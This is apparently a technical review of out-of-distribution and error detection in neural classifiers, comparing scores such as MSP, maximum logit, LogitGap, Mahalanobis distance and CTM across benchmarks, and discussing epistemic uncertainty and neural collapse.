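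Long and colleagues explain the overall improvement by what the network learns from the labels. In their simplified linear model, the inputs of class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution around a mean $\mu_k$. Training shrinks the classifier's weights to zero in every direction along which the class means do not differ, so the classifier remains sensitive only to the space spanned by the differences between the means. For $K$ classes, this space has at most $K-1$ dimensions. The classifier cannot detect a new kind of input that differs from the familiar classes only outside this space. A classifier that has to separate huskies from malamutes must keep information about ears and coats, which may also help it detect a new breed.

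Two further experiments support this account while keeping the training images fixed. In one, Long and colleagues merged ImageNet classes that share a parent category. This left fewer and less similar classes, but the best AUROC among the tested scores fell. In the other, they used pictures of 300 kinds of object in five visual styles. Using MSP, a network trained to classify the objects detected new kinds of object with an AUROC of 75%, compared with 51% for a network trained on the same pictures to classify the style.

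These results seem to contradict the class-count experiment, in which more classes made detection worse. A difference in training may partly explain this. Huang and Li used features from a network pre-trained on all of ImageNet-1K, and in their main experiments they retrained only the last layer. If they did the same for the subsets, even their 50-class classifier had features that could distinguish 1,000 classes, so it would have benefited from fine labels without having similar classes to spread its predictions across. Long and colleagues trained their dog classifiers from scratch, so the ones trained on coarse labels also learned coarser features.

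Industrial classifiers can have few classes that look very similar. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) built *ICONIC-444*, a dataset of 3.1 million images from a sorting machine, and defined four tasks, including one with 12 types of wheat and one with 324 kinds of food. They tested 22 OOD scores and concluded that the scores did not reliably detect even images quite unlike the training data, so having few classes does not guarantee easy detection. The tasks also differ in training data, with about 7,000 images per class for wheat and 900 for food, so the number of classes alone can't explain differences between their results.

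### Changing the class list without retraining

Vision-language models allow a cleaner comparison because classes can be added as written descriptions without changing the network. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested one such model, CLIP, with 100 ImageNet classes and with all 1,000, using OOD images from the same three collections each time. The AUROCs below include those for a new score, LogitGap.

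| Classes | MSP | Maximum logit | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.4% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 77.0% | 79.2% |

MSP and the maximum logit both lost about 13 points when the class list grew. This appears to conflict with the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that unnormalised logits "are not affected by the number of classes". Logits do avoid the division in the softmax formula, but their maximum can still change. In CLIP, the logit for a class depends only on the image and the description of that class, so adding classes can never lower an image's maximum logit. It also gives an unfamiliar image more chances to match a description well. A familiar image gains less because the right description is already on the list.

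Chance alone can produce a sizeable effect of this kind. If an unfamiliar image's logits were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum would be about 1.5 with ten classes and 3.2 with 1,000. Real logits are not independent, and the longer list also added ID images from 900 more classes, some of which CLIP may recognise poorly. Still, the result shows that adding classes can hurt OOD detection without spreading probability. The maximum logit also had no advantage over MSP here, so its advantage depends on the model.

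LogitGap takes the average distance between the top logit and the next $N-1$:

$$S_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left(v_{(1)} - v_{(j)}\right)$$

By default, $N$ is 20% of the number of classes. The paper leaves out the remaining logits because they are similar for ID and OOD images and mostly add noise, and their number grows with the class count. The improvement over MSP was modest, about one point with 100 classes and two with 1,000. On a conventional CIFAR-10 classifier, AUROC also rose, from 89.8% to 90.6%.

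LogitGap helps to identify what goes wrong with MSP. Like MSP, it uses only differences between logits, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect. Yet with 1,000 classes and $N = 200$, it gives the ambiguous dog from the earlier example a score of 11.9 and the unfamiliar object a score of 5, the right order for OOD detection. The dog therefore looks unfamiliar under MSP because the exponential gives heavy weight to the nearest rival, not because MSP loses the overall level of the logits. LogitGap averages that rival with 198 others. With $N = 2$, LogitGap is the margin. The dog then scores 0.2 and the object still scores 5, so the dog is the one to reject, which is correct for catching errors among familiar images.

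## Ambiguous photographs and unfamiliar objects: uncertainty about the label is not novelty

A photograph of a dog that could be either of two breeds is hard to label, but it isn't unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, base a general criticism of OOD detection on this distinction. Logit scores such as MSP measure uncertainty about which known label is right. Feature-based scores measure how unusual the network's internal representation of an input is. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. The three properties often occur together, which is why the scores work at all, but an input can have some without the others, as in these made-up inputs to the cat-and-dog network.

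| Input | Label uncertain | Features unusual | From another distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat beside a dog | Yes | No | No |
| Hairless cat, rare in the training data | No | Yes | No |
| Aeroplane, deep on the dog side | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wolf that looks like a husky | No | No | Yes |

MSP would reject only the photograph of both animals, which is ID. The Mahalanobis distance would reject the aeroplane, but also the hairless cat. Both scores would accept the wolf. Li and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong tool for OOD detection and that no simple fix exists. Their experiments provide strong evidence that such cases occur, but less evidence about how often they would matter in practice.

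### Uncertain on familiar images, confident on unfamiliar ones

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, but each has only one label. Li and colleagues used a later set of human annotations to find these images. They tested whether logit scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose subjects fall outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. AUROC was only about 0.6. The networks tested included four trained on ImageNet and a much larger DINOv2 vision transformer pre-trained on 142 million images.

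AUROC averages over the ID images, so the ambiguous ones lower a benchmark's score by an amount that depends on how common they are. If they made up a fifth of the ID set and had an AUROC of 60%, and the rest had 85%, the overall figure would be 80%. Low confidence on these images also doesn't always help catch errors, because the network may well be right. A photograph of a desk with a laptop on it has two valid labels, and the network may have picked either one.

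*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared the scores of 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet with disagreement among human annotators, a measure of label ambiguity. Nearly all the methods had a rank correlation with disagreement between 0.37 and 0.46. The Mahalanobis distance had no such correlation and also failed to separate correct from wrong predictions on ID images, yet it was the best of the 18 at detecting shifted images. It had an advantage in that comparison because Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on the same kind of distorted photograph used in the test, and its lead disappeared when they made the distortions stronger. The distortions also introduced no new classes, so the test covered only covariate shift. Still, a score that detects a change in the inputs but ignores label ambiguity is what we would expect if the two are different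 properties.

The opposite failure is high confidence on an OOD input. Li and colleagues found this in the "Striped" class of the Textures dataset, where a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was about as confident as it was on ID images. All the logit scores they tried performed close to chance. ImageNet includes zebras and tigers, so stripes may be good evidence for some of its classes. Results were better on the full dataset, which has 47 texture classes.

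They found a simpler case with LeNet-5, a small, early neural network design. They trained it to tell automobiles from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

Their text experiment used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96% accurate on its ID test set, MultiNLI. On sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, the logit scores had an FPR95 of 95% to 96%, about the same as random scores would have. On a third dataset, QNLI, FPR95 was above 92% according to the paper's text, but 83% to 88% according to its table.

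SNLI is weak evidence of failure because its task and three labels are the same as MultiNLI's, although its sentences come from image captions. This is a covariate shift, and BART may have labelled many of the pairs correctly. QNLI is a better test because its task is to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. Accepting more than four fifths of the QNLI pairs is a real failure.

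### What a classifier that has seen the OOD images can do

Feature-based scores avoid confusing label uncertainty with novelty, but they can only use what the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. With dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Training did not require the network to tell the two animals apart, just as it did not require the coarse classifiers that Long and colleagues trained to distinguish breeds.

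Li and colleagues used an "oracle" to measure how much of the detection error comes from the features and how much from the score. They computed a trained network's features for ID and OOD images, trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and tested it on other images from the same two datasets. A real detector doesn't have these OOD examples to train on, so they use the oracle's AUROC as an estimate of the best that any feature-based score could achieve. They call the shortfall from 100% irreducible error.

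Li and colleagues also compared choices of features. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together, and kept whichever number of components between 32 and 256 gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, and in the two vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The features therefore contained the useful information, but the ordinary distance mixed it with directions that didn't help. The best directions also depended on the OOD set, and those chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

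Increasing model size reduced both problems only slowly. For each of twelve networks, the best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle on ImageNet-OOD. The oracle's error was above 5% even with the largest network, the DINOv2 transformer.

The oracle is not a strict bound, because a linear classifier can miss patterns that a more flexible one would find. A more serious problem is that the oracle may learn to recognise the particular OOD dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested this on 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 designs. They fitted one linear classifier to ID features and features of images from the OOD dataset used in the test, and another with that whole dataset held out and replaced by the other OOD datasets. They compared both with VarRatio, a score that needs no OOD data. VarRatio treats an image as familiar if it lies close to one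 class mean and its distances to the classes vary widely.

| Score | ImageNet, same OOD set | ImageNet, new OOD set | CIFAR-100, same OOD set | CIFAR-100, new OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| VarRatio | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |

On ImageNet, the linear classifier's lead shrank from almost ten points to 2.5 when the OOD dataset was new. On CIFAR-100, its lead became a six-point deficit. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network gave almost the same results, so being restricted to linear patterns made little difference here.

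The oracle of Li and colleagues has the same design as Lee and Kang's first condition, although Lee and Kang don't discuss it and only some of the OOD sets are the same. If the oracle benefits in the same way as that condition, the gap between it and existing scores overstates how much a better score could gain, and its remaining error underestimates the error that a real detector can't avoid. Both corrections support the claim that ID-only detectors have a ceiling, and they suggest that existing scores are closer to that ceiling than they appear when compared with the oracle.

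In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) replies directly to Li and colleagues and describes the two sets of findings as complementary. Over 19 test settings, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without that access matched it. Balachandran also traced one failure to the training data rather than the detector. On a set of scanned documents, a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.326 when memos were the OOD class. The model's training data had included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

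In the faulty version of the test, the linear classifier separated the memos perfectly because the model had learned what a memo looks like. An oracle's high AUROC therefore shows that two groups of inputs differ in feature space, but not that one of them is new. Any two classes that the network has learned well also differ in feature space.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

One natural fix is to split label uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts and keep only the epistemic part, which should indicate novelty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. A blurred photograph may not contain enough detail to tell a cat from a dog, and more training data wouldn't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data reduces it.

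To estimate the two parts, researchers use many plausible versions of a model instead of one. These may be an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points, or a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights $\theta$ given the training data. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits into two terms:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

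The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions and estimates the aleatoric part. The second, the mutual information between label and weights, measures how much the versions disagree, and estimates the epistemic part. With two networks and entropy in bits, some made-up cases look like this:

| Input | Network 1 (cat, dog) | Network 2 (cat, dog) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
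|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry cat | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Page of text | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aeroplane | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement between the two networks distinguishes the blurry cat from the page of text, which total entropy can't do. Neither measure detects the aeroplane, because both networks confidently give it the same wrong label.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed how ambiguity and novelty can be confused. They built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits that could be read as more than one number to the usual handwritten ones. A single network's softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, but it ranged from low to high for unfamiliar pictures of clothing. They proposed using entropy to detect ambiguity and a separate estimate of how densely the training features fill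 the region around an input to detect novelty. The density estimate worked only when they constrained the network so that different inputs kept different features.

Standard benchmarks can hide the problem because their images are mostly unambiguous, as *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) also points out. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.4% for softmax entropy and 97.9% for feature density. With an ensemble of five networks, isolating epistemic uncertainty did not improve detection, since mutual information reached 97.2% and total entropy 97.7%.

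Li and colleagues object in principle to using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. As a model sees more ID data, the posterior narrows around one set of weights, models drawn from it stop disagreeing, and epistemic uncertainty approaches zero for every input, even though unfamiliar objects are still OOD. They illustrate this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that has a Bayesian last layer on top of fixed features. With more training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse until it was close to that of an ordinary network.

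Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) gave an earlier, minimal version of the argument in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* Suppose only two hypotheses are possible, and they make different predictions everywhere. A little data rules one out, and then no uncertainty remains, even far from the data. But in their counterexample, a Gaussian process with a common choice of kernel, a training point reduces uncertainty only in its own neighbourhood, so the model stays uncertain far away however much ID data it receives. Whether epistemic uncertainty vanishes on OOD inputs depends on how the model generalises, and Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee either outcome. In a follow-up, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) suggest that good generalisation and good OOD detection may trade off.

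The argument has another gap: a quantity can shrink towards zero and still rank inputs well. In Bayesian linear regression on fixed features $f$, with $n$ training examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the epistemic variance of a prediction is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, f^\top C^{-1} f,$$

where $C$ is the average of $ff^\top$ over the training data. Ten times as much data divides this by ten for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. The order of the inputs doesn't change, so neither does AUROC. What remains after the scaling is a distance much like the Mahalanobis distance. Li and colleagues plotted the MSP of the averaged prediction, in which a shrinking epistemic part matters less and less. A score based on disagreement alone might not have declined.

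In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) ran a related test, enlarging the models instead of adding data. Wider networks disagreed less with each other, even on OOD images, but AUROC for telling handwritten digits from clothing improved slightly. When Kirsch instead grouped CIFAR-10 networks into ensembles and measured disagreement between the ensembles, AUROC fell slowly as the ensembles grew.

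A more practical difficulty is that the epistemic estimate also depends on confidence. With two classes and small differences between the networks, the mutual information (in natural units) is about

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(v_1 - v_2),$$

where $p$ is the average probability of one class and $v_1 - v_2$ is the difference between the two logits. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split and 0.029 when $p$ is 0.97. If their logits vary equally, an ambiguous cat therefore gets almost nine times the epistemic uncertainty of an aeroplane that the networks confidently call a dog.

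Mucsányi and colleagues found that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were strongly correlated on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce both. They attribute some of this correlation to the data, since ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but estimate that the data accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, report a similar coupling in an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks. SVHN images tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of in-distribution images. This is hard to reconcile with the 97.2% AUROC that Mukhoti and colleagues obtained from mutual information on the same pair of datasets, also with five networks. Differences in the networks or their training may explain the discrepancy.

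### Modelling the inputs themselves

Aldomà and colleagues take up the criticism by Li and colleagues and propose a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the input belongs to the domain at all. They would estimate it with a model of the inputs, $p(x)$, alongside the usual model of the labels. Li and colleagues had already rejected this solution, on the grounds that an input's probability under the ID distribution is not the probability that it is OOD. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is OOD as

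$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

Their example has one-dimensional inputs, with ID values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The logarithm of the ratio of OOD density to ID density is $2x - 2$, so the best detector rejects large values. It should accept −3, which is rare among ID inputs but much rarer among OOD ones. A score based on ID density would reject −3 before 1.5, although 1.5 is more likely to be OOD. The AUROC is 92% for the ratio and 86% for the ID density.

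The better detector requires knowledge of where the OOD inputs lie. Without it, one might assume that they are spread evenly over the possible values. The numerator is then constant, so ranking inputs by ID density is ideal. This is a reasonable default, but what counts as "evenly" depends on how the inputs are represented, because a spread that is even over pixel values isn't even over features.

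Li and colleagues also show that better models of ID data can be worse detectors. When they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary, the Gaussian model fitted ID data less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. The Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It could reconstruct texture images accurately without having trained on them.

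### Far OOD inputs, broad pretraining and the claim that no fix exists

These results show that no score from a classifier trained only on ID data can detect every kind of novelty, because some OOD inputs will have ordinary features and confident labels. A score can still be useful if it detects most of the OOD inputs that a system is likely to receive. Simple scores can detect inputs very unlike the training data, with AUROCs of 94% to 98% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. VarRatio's average AUROC on ImageNet, over a mix of near and far OOD sets, is lower at 89% but still well above chance.

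Li and colleagues emphasise less favourable results. MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5% across 14 networks and three OOD sets, although this metric penalises MSP for giving misclassified inputs low scores. The results varied greatly between networks.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
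| Largest DINOv2 transformer | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

The larger network, with its broader pretraining, accepted far fewer OOD images. It still accepted a third of the textures, which is too many for a system where each accepted image could cause harm, but the improvement required no new detection method. Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pretraining generally helps, but correctly say that it doesn't remove the mismatch. This is a weaker claim than saying that no easy change helps.

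Pretraining may help partly because the network has already seen the supposedly new objects. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that the AUROC of MSP rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%, and then varied more. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K did markedly better on ImageNet-OOD with little change in accuracy. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so they were OOD for the final classifier but not for the features beneath it. A team that knows which unfamiliar objects to expect could deliberately include them in pretraining, but this result is weak evidence that pretraining helps with objects it didn't include.

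The link with accuracy may not be causal either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors and eight OOD sets on 56 ResNet-50 networks, which shared the same design but were trained on ImageNet in different ways. They dispute the common assumption that higher ID accuracy means better OOD detection. The trend across the 54 networks may therefore owe more to their designs and pretraining data than to their accuracy.

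Other fixes helped in fewer cases. Adding the normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores helped some networks on Textures but did not clearly help on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues also gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines a third class for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on sample OOD images, also depends on which samples are chosen.

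Li and colleagues question whether detection is the right aim for covariate shift. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a classifier that still labels the new images correctly is more useful than one that rejects them for looking different. Developers already design and train networks to ignore such changes, so high confidence on the new images can be a sign that the training worked.

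## Benchmarks that rank the same scores on errors and on unfamiliar inputs

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested one score for detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs, but many later researchers designed and tested their methods for only one of these tasks. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that a deployed system has to catch both kinds of failure. They tested ten methods on both tasks and found that methods designed for one often did badly at the other.

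### Two benchmarks that combined the tasks

In their larger test, Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes. They used 200 related ImageNet classes as near-OOD inputs, and photographs of food, objects and scenes as far-OOD inputs. The table gives AURC × 1,000 for errors (lower is better) and AUROC for OOD detection (higher is better).

| Method | Errors, AURC | Near OOD | Objects | Food |
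|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 42.1 | 77.5% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| ODIN | 45.3 | 77.4% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| OpenMax | 59.1 | 75.6% | 88.0% | 67.5% |
| ReAct | 67.3 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 68.2% |
| Energy, with outlier training | 74.1 | 77.9% | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 29.6 | 79.1% | 87.0% | 80.7% |

ODIN, OpenMax, ReAct and energy are all methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. ODIN (Liang et al., 2017) divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax, and can also alter the input slightly. OpenMax estimates the probability that the input belongs to none of the classes, and ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network.

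All four were worse than MSP at detecting errors. Their accuracy was within half a point of MSP's, so the difference comes mainly from how they ranked the predictions. ODIN's result is the easiest to explain because it used the same networks as MSP and in this test changed only the temperature, to 10. A high temperature makes the top probability depend less on the next most likely class and more on the average of all the others, much as LogitGap does. ODIN was only slightly worse than MSP here, which could be chance, but on a smaller test with 40 CIFAR-100 classes it worsened AURC from 75 to 89.

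The OOD methods weren't reliably better at detecting OOD inputs either. OpenMax beat MSP by five points on objects but lost to it by 13 on food. The ensemble did best on errors, partly because it was three points more accurate and AURC also reflects accuracy.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, added covariate shift to the comparison. They argued that several research fields share the aim of preventing silent failures, which are wrong predictions that a system accepts without warning. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, has six training sets. The test inputs include blurred or noisy images and unseen subtypes of the trained classes, as well as new classes.

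The benchmark uses AURC as its main measure because some scores come with their own training method, and that training changes which images the network misclassifies. AUROC can improve if the training adds errors that are easy to detect, while AURC counts those added errors against the method.

These results are for a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, again as AURC multiplied by 1,000. The last three columns use other datasets as OOD inputs.

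| Score | Errors | Corrupted images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 14.2 | 69.0 | 238 | 456 | 255 |
| Maximum logit | 23.5 | 79.0 | 226 | 452 | 253 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.4 | 83.4 | 219 | 470 | 222 |

MSP did best where the classes stayed the same, but the maximum logit beat it on all three sets of new classes, and the Mahalanobis distance beat both on two of those sets. AURC values for new classes are high because every OOD input counts as an error. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 189. The maximum logit removed about a quarter of MSP's excess over that minimum.

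Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method they tested beat simple softmax scores across the whole range of failures. They also found a numerical fault that can make MSP look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, 82% of the transformer's top probabilities on CIFAR-10 were rounded to exactly 1, so they could no longer be ranked against each other. With 64-bit precision, AUROC for detecting errors rose from 86% to 95%. A comparison that overlooks this rounding may credit a new score with an advantage that MSP could have matched at higher precision.

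### Two networks, four training sets and about 20 scores

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) extended FD-Shifts to about 20 scores and examined how the scores' rankings depend on the network and the number of classes. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They used four training sets for both networks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and SuperCIFAR-100, which groups the CIFAR-100 classes into broader ones such as fish and flowers.

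Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a vision-language model. The groups don't always match intuition. For CIFAR-10, house numbers are mid OOD and scenes and textures are far, but for TinyImageNet the order is reversed. The near group for CIFAR-100 includes TinyImageNet, some of whose images may not be OOD at all. Kim and colleagues removed 42 of TinyImageNet's 200 classes because they overlapped with CIFAR-100 classes, as "school bus" does with "bus". Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe no such filtering.

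Besides AURC, they used a newer measure called AUGRC, from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). AURC divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted inputs, so an error near the top of the ranking has a very large effect. If the most confident of eight predictions is wrong, it adds 0.34 to AURC, but in fourth place it would add only 0.11. AUGRC divides by the total number of inputs instead. It is the share of all inputs that the system both labels wrongly and accepts, averaged over every level of coverage. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC measures error detection,

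$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

With a perfect ranking, only the second term remains. In the toy set of cats and dogs, where accuracy on the eight ID inputs is 75%, AUGRC is 0.047 for MSP and 0.094 for the energy score.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores within each combination of dataset, training method and run, and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. They then reported the leading group, in which no two scores differed significantly, though some may still be better than others.

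One small example compares six scores for detecting errors on CIFAR-10. Over 15 comparisons, the average ranks were 1.7 for GEN (a variant of entropy computed from the largest softmax probabilities), 2.2 for a learned confidence, 3.1 for MSP and 5.5 for the energy score, which came last. GEN and the learned confidence formed the leading group, with MSP just behind.

Several of the scores that did well on OOD inputs use the feature vector:

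| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| CTM | Cosine between the feature vector and the closest class's weight vector in the last layer |
| fDBD | Average distance to the boundaries with other classes, divided by the distance from the average training feature |
| NNGuide | Energy score multiplied by similarity to the nearest training images |
| GradNorm | Size of the feature vector multiplied by how far the probabilities are from uniform |
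| Kernel PCA error | How poorly a curved surface fitted to the training features reproduces the feature vector |

The leading scores depended on both the task and the network.

| Inputs to reject | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ID errors | GEN, MSP | GEN, MSP and two other entropy scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Mid and far OOD | CTM, NNGuide, fDBD | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

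The energy score ranked last of six on CIFAR-10 errors but was in the leading group on near OOD inputs, with the same network design and training set. Softmax-based scores were best for errors on both networks, while the best score for OOD inputs differed between the two. A developer could therefore choose an error score with some confidence before seeing any results, but would need to test OOD scores on the actual network.

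The number of classes also affected which scores did best. On VGG-13, the logit scores became less dominant as the number of classes increased, and CTM did especially well on TinyImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that the maximum logit did better relative to MSP on larger problems, but they didn't compare it with the newer feature-based scores. On the transformer, GradNorm improved with more classes, while kernel PCA did better with fewer.

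The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet before fine-tuning and VGG-13 was not, so these differences could come from the architecture, the pretraining or both. TinyImageNet is also a subset of ImageNet, so some of the images meant to be unfamiliar to the transformer came from classes it had already been trained on.

### Neural collapse as an explanation

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the rankings by how each network arranges its features. Late in training, the features of each class often gather around one point, the class mean. The class means settle at nearly equal distances and angles from one another, and each class's weight vector in the last layer points in the same direction as the class mean. This pattern is called neural collapse. In a fully collapsed cat-and-dog network, all cats would have almost the same features, and the cat and dog means would lie in opposite directions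 from the overall average.

The table gives two of their measurements. Spread is the variation within classes relative to the variation between classes. Alignment is the cosine between the weights and the class means, calculated here from their published measure of mismatch. Complete collapse would mean a spread of 0 and an alignment of 1.

| Training set | VGG-13, spread | VGG-13, alignment | Transformer, spread | Transformer, alignment |
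|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.37 |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 0.010 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.008 | 0.94 | 0.012 | 0.57 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.037 | 0.44 |

VGG-13 was close to collapse, especially on TinyImageNet, and this is where CTM did best. Ignoring a constant, the logit for class $c$ is

$$v_c = \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert\cos\theta_c,$$

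where $w_c$ is the weight vector, $f$ the feature vector and $\theta_c$ the angle between them. CTM keeps only the cosine. In a collapsed network, a typical cat points along the cat direction and has a cosine near 1. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a feature vector that is twice as long but 60 degrees away from that direction. Its cosine is 0.5, so its cat logit equals that of the typical cat. The maximum logit can't separate the two, but CTM can. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that far OOD images sometimes have such long feature vectors, and that this is why the logit scores lose their lead there.

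The same geometry may explain why CTM is weaker on errors. An unusual background might push a cat's features in a direction unrelated to either class. The logits stay the same and the label may well be right, but the feature vector is longer, so its cosine with the cat direction falls. CTM then gives a correct prediction a lower score because the input is unusual.

On CIFAR-100, where VGG-13's weights and class means were less well aligned, fDBD joined the top-scoring detectors. This is because poorer alignment makes the class mean a worse guide to the network's decision boundaries, and fDBD measures the distance to those boundaries directly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also attribute CTM's weaker results there to a lack of tight clusters, but the clusters were about as tight on CIFAR-10.

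For the transformer, alignment was low throughout, so scores that rely on class prototypes had less information to use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that the transformer's features keep a large component from pretraining that is irrelevant to the new task. Projecting the features onto the directions typical of the predicted class removes much of this component, and doing this first improved both GradNorm and kernel PCA. They also say that the component is orthogonal to the last layer's weights and that it blurs the softmax probabilities. These two claims conflict, because a component orthogonal to the weights can't change the logits, which determine the probabilities. It could still distort GradNorm by changing the size of the feature vector.

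Neural collapse plausibly explains why CTM does well on TinyImageNet, but the evidence is only that measurements of collapse match the rankings of the scores. With two networks, four training sets and several measures of collapse, some measure is likely to fit most rankings. A stronger test would be to train one network to different degrees of collapse and check whether the best-performing score changes as predicted.

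### Monte Carlo dropout and the number of classes

Dropout switches off random units in a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran each image through the network 50 times and averaged the predictions, as a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. The table gives their best AUGRC for errors (multiplied by 1,000) with and without Monte Carlo dropout, and the number of OOD datasets, out of eight, on which the best result improved with it.

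| Training set | Errors, without | Errors, with | OOD datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.91 | 4.54 | 1 |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 145.7 | 144.6 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.4 | 52.6 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet | 97.1 | 91.4 | 8 |

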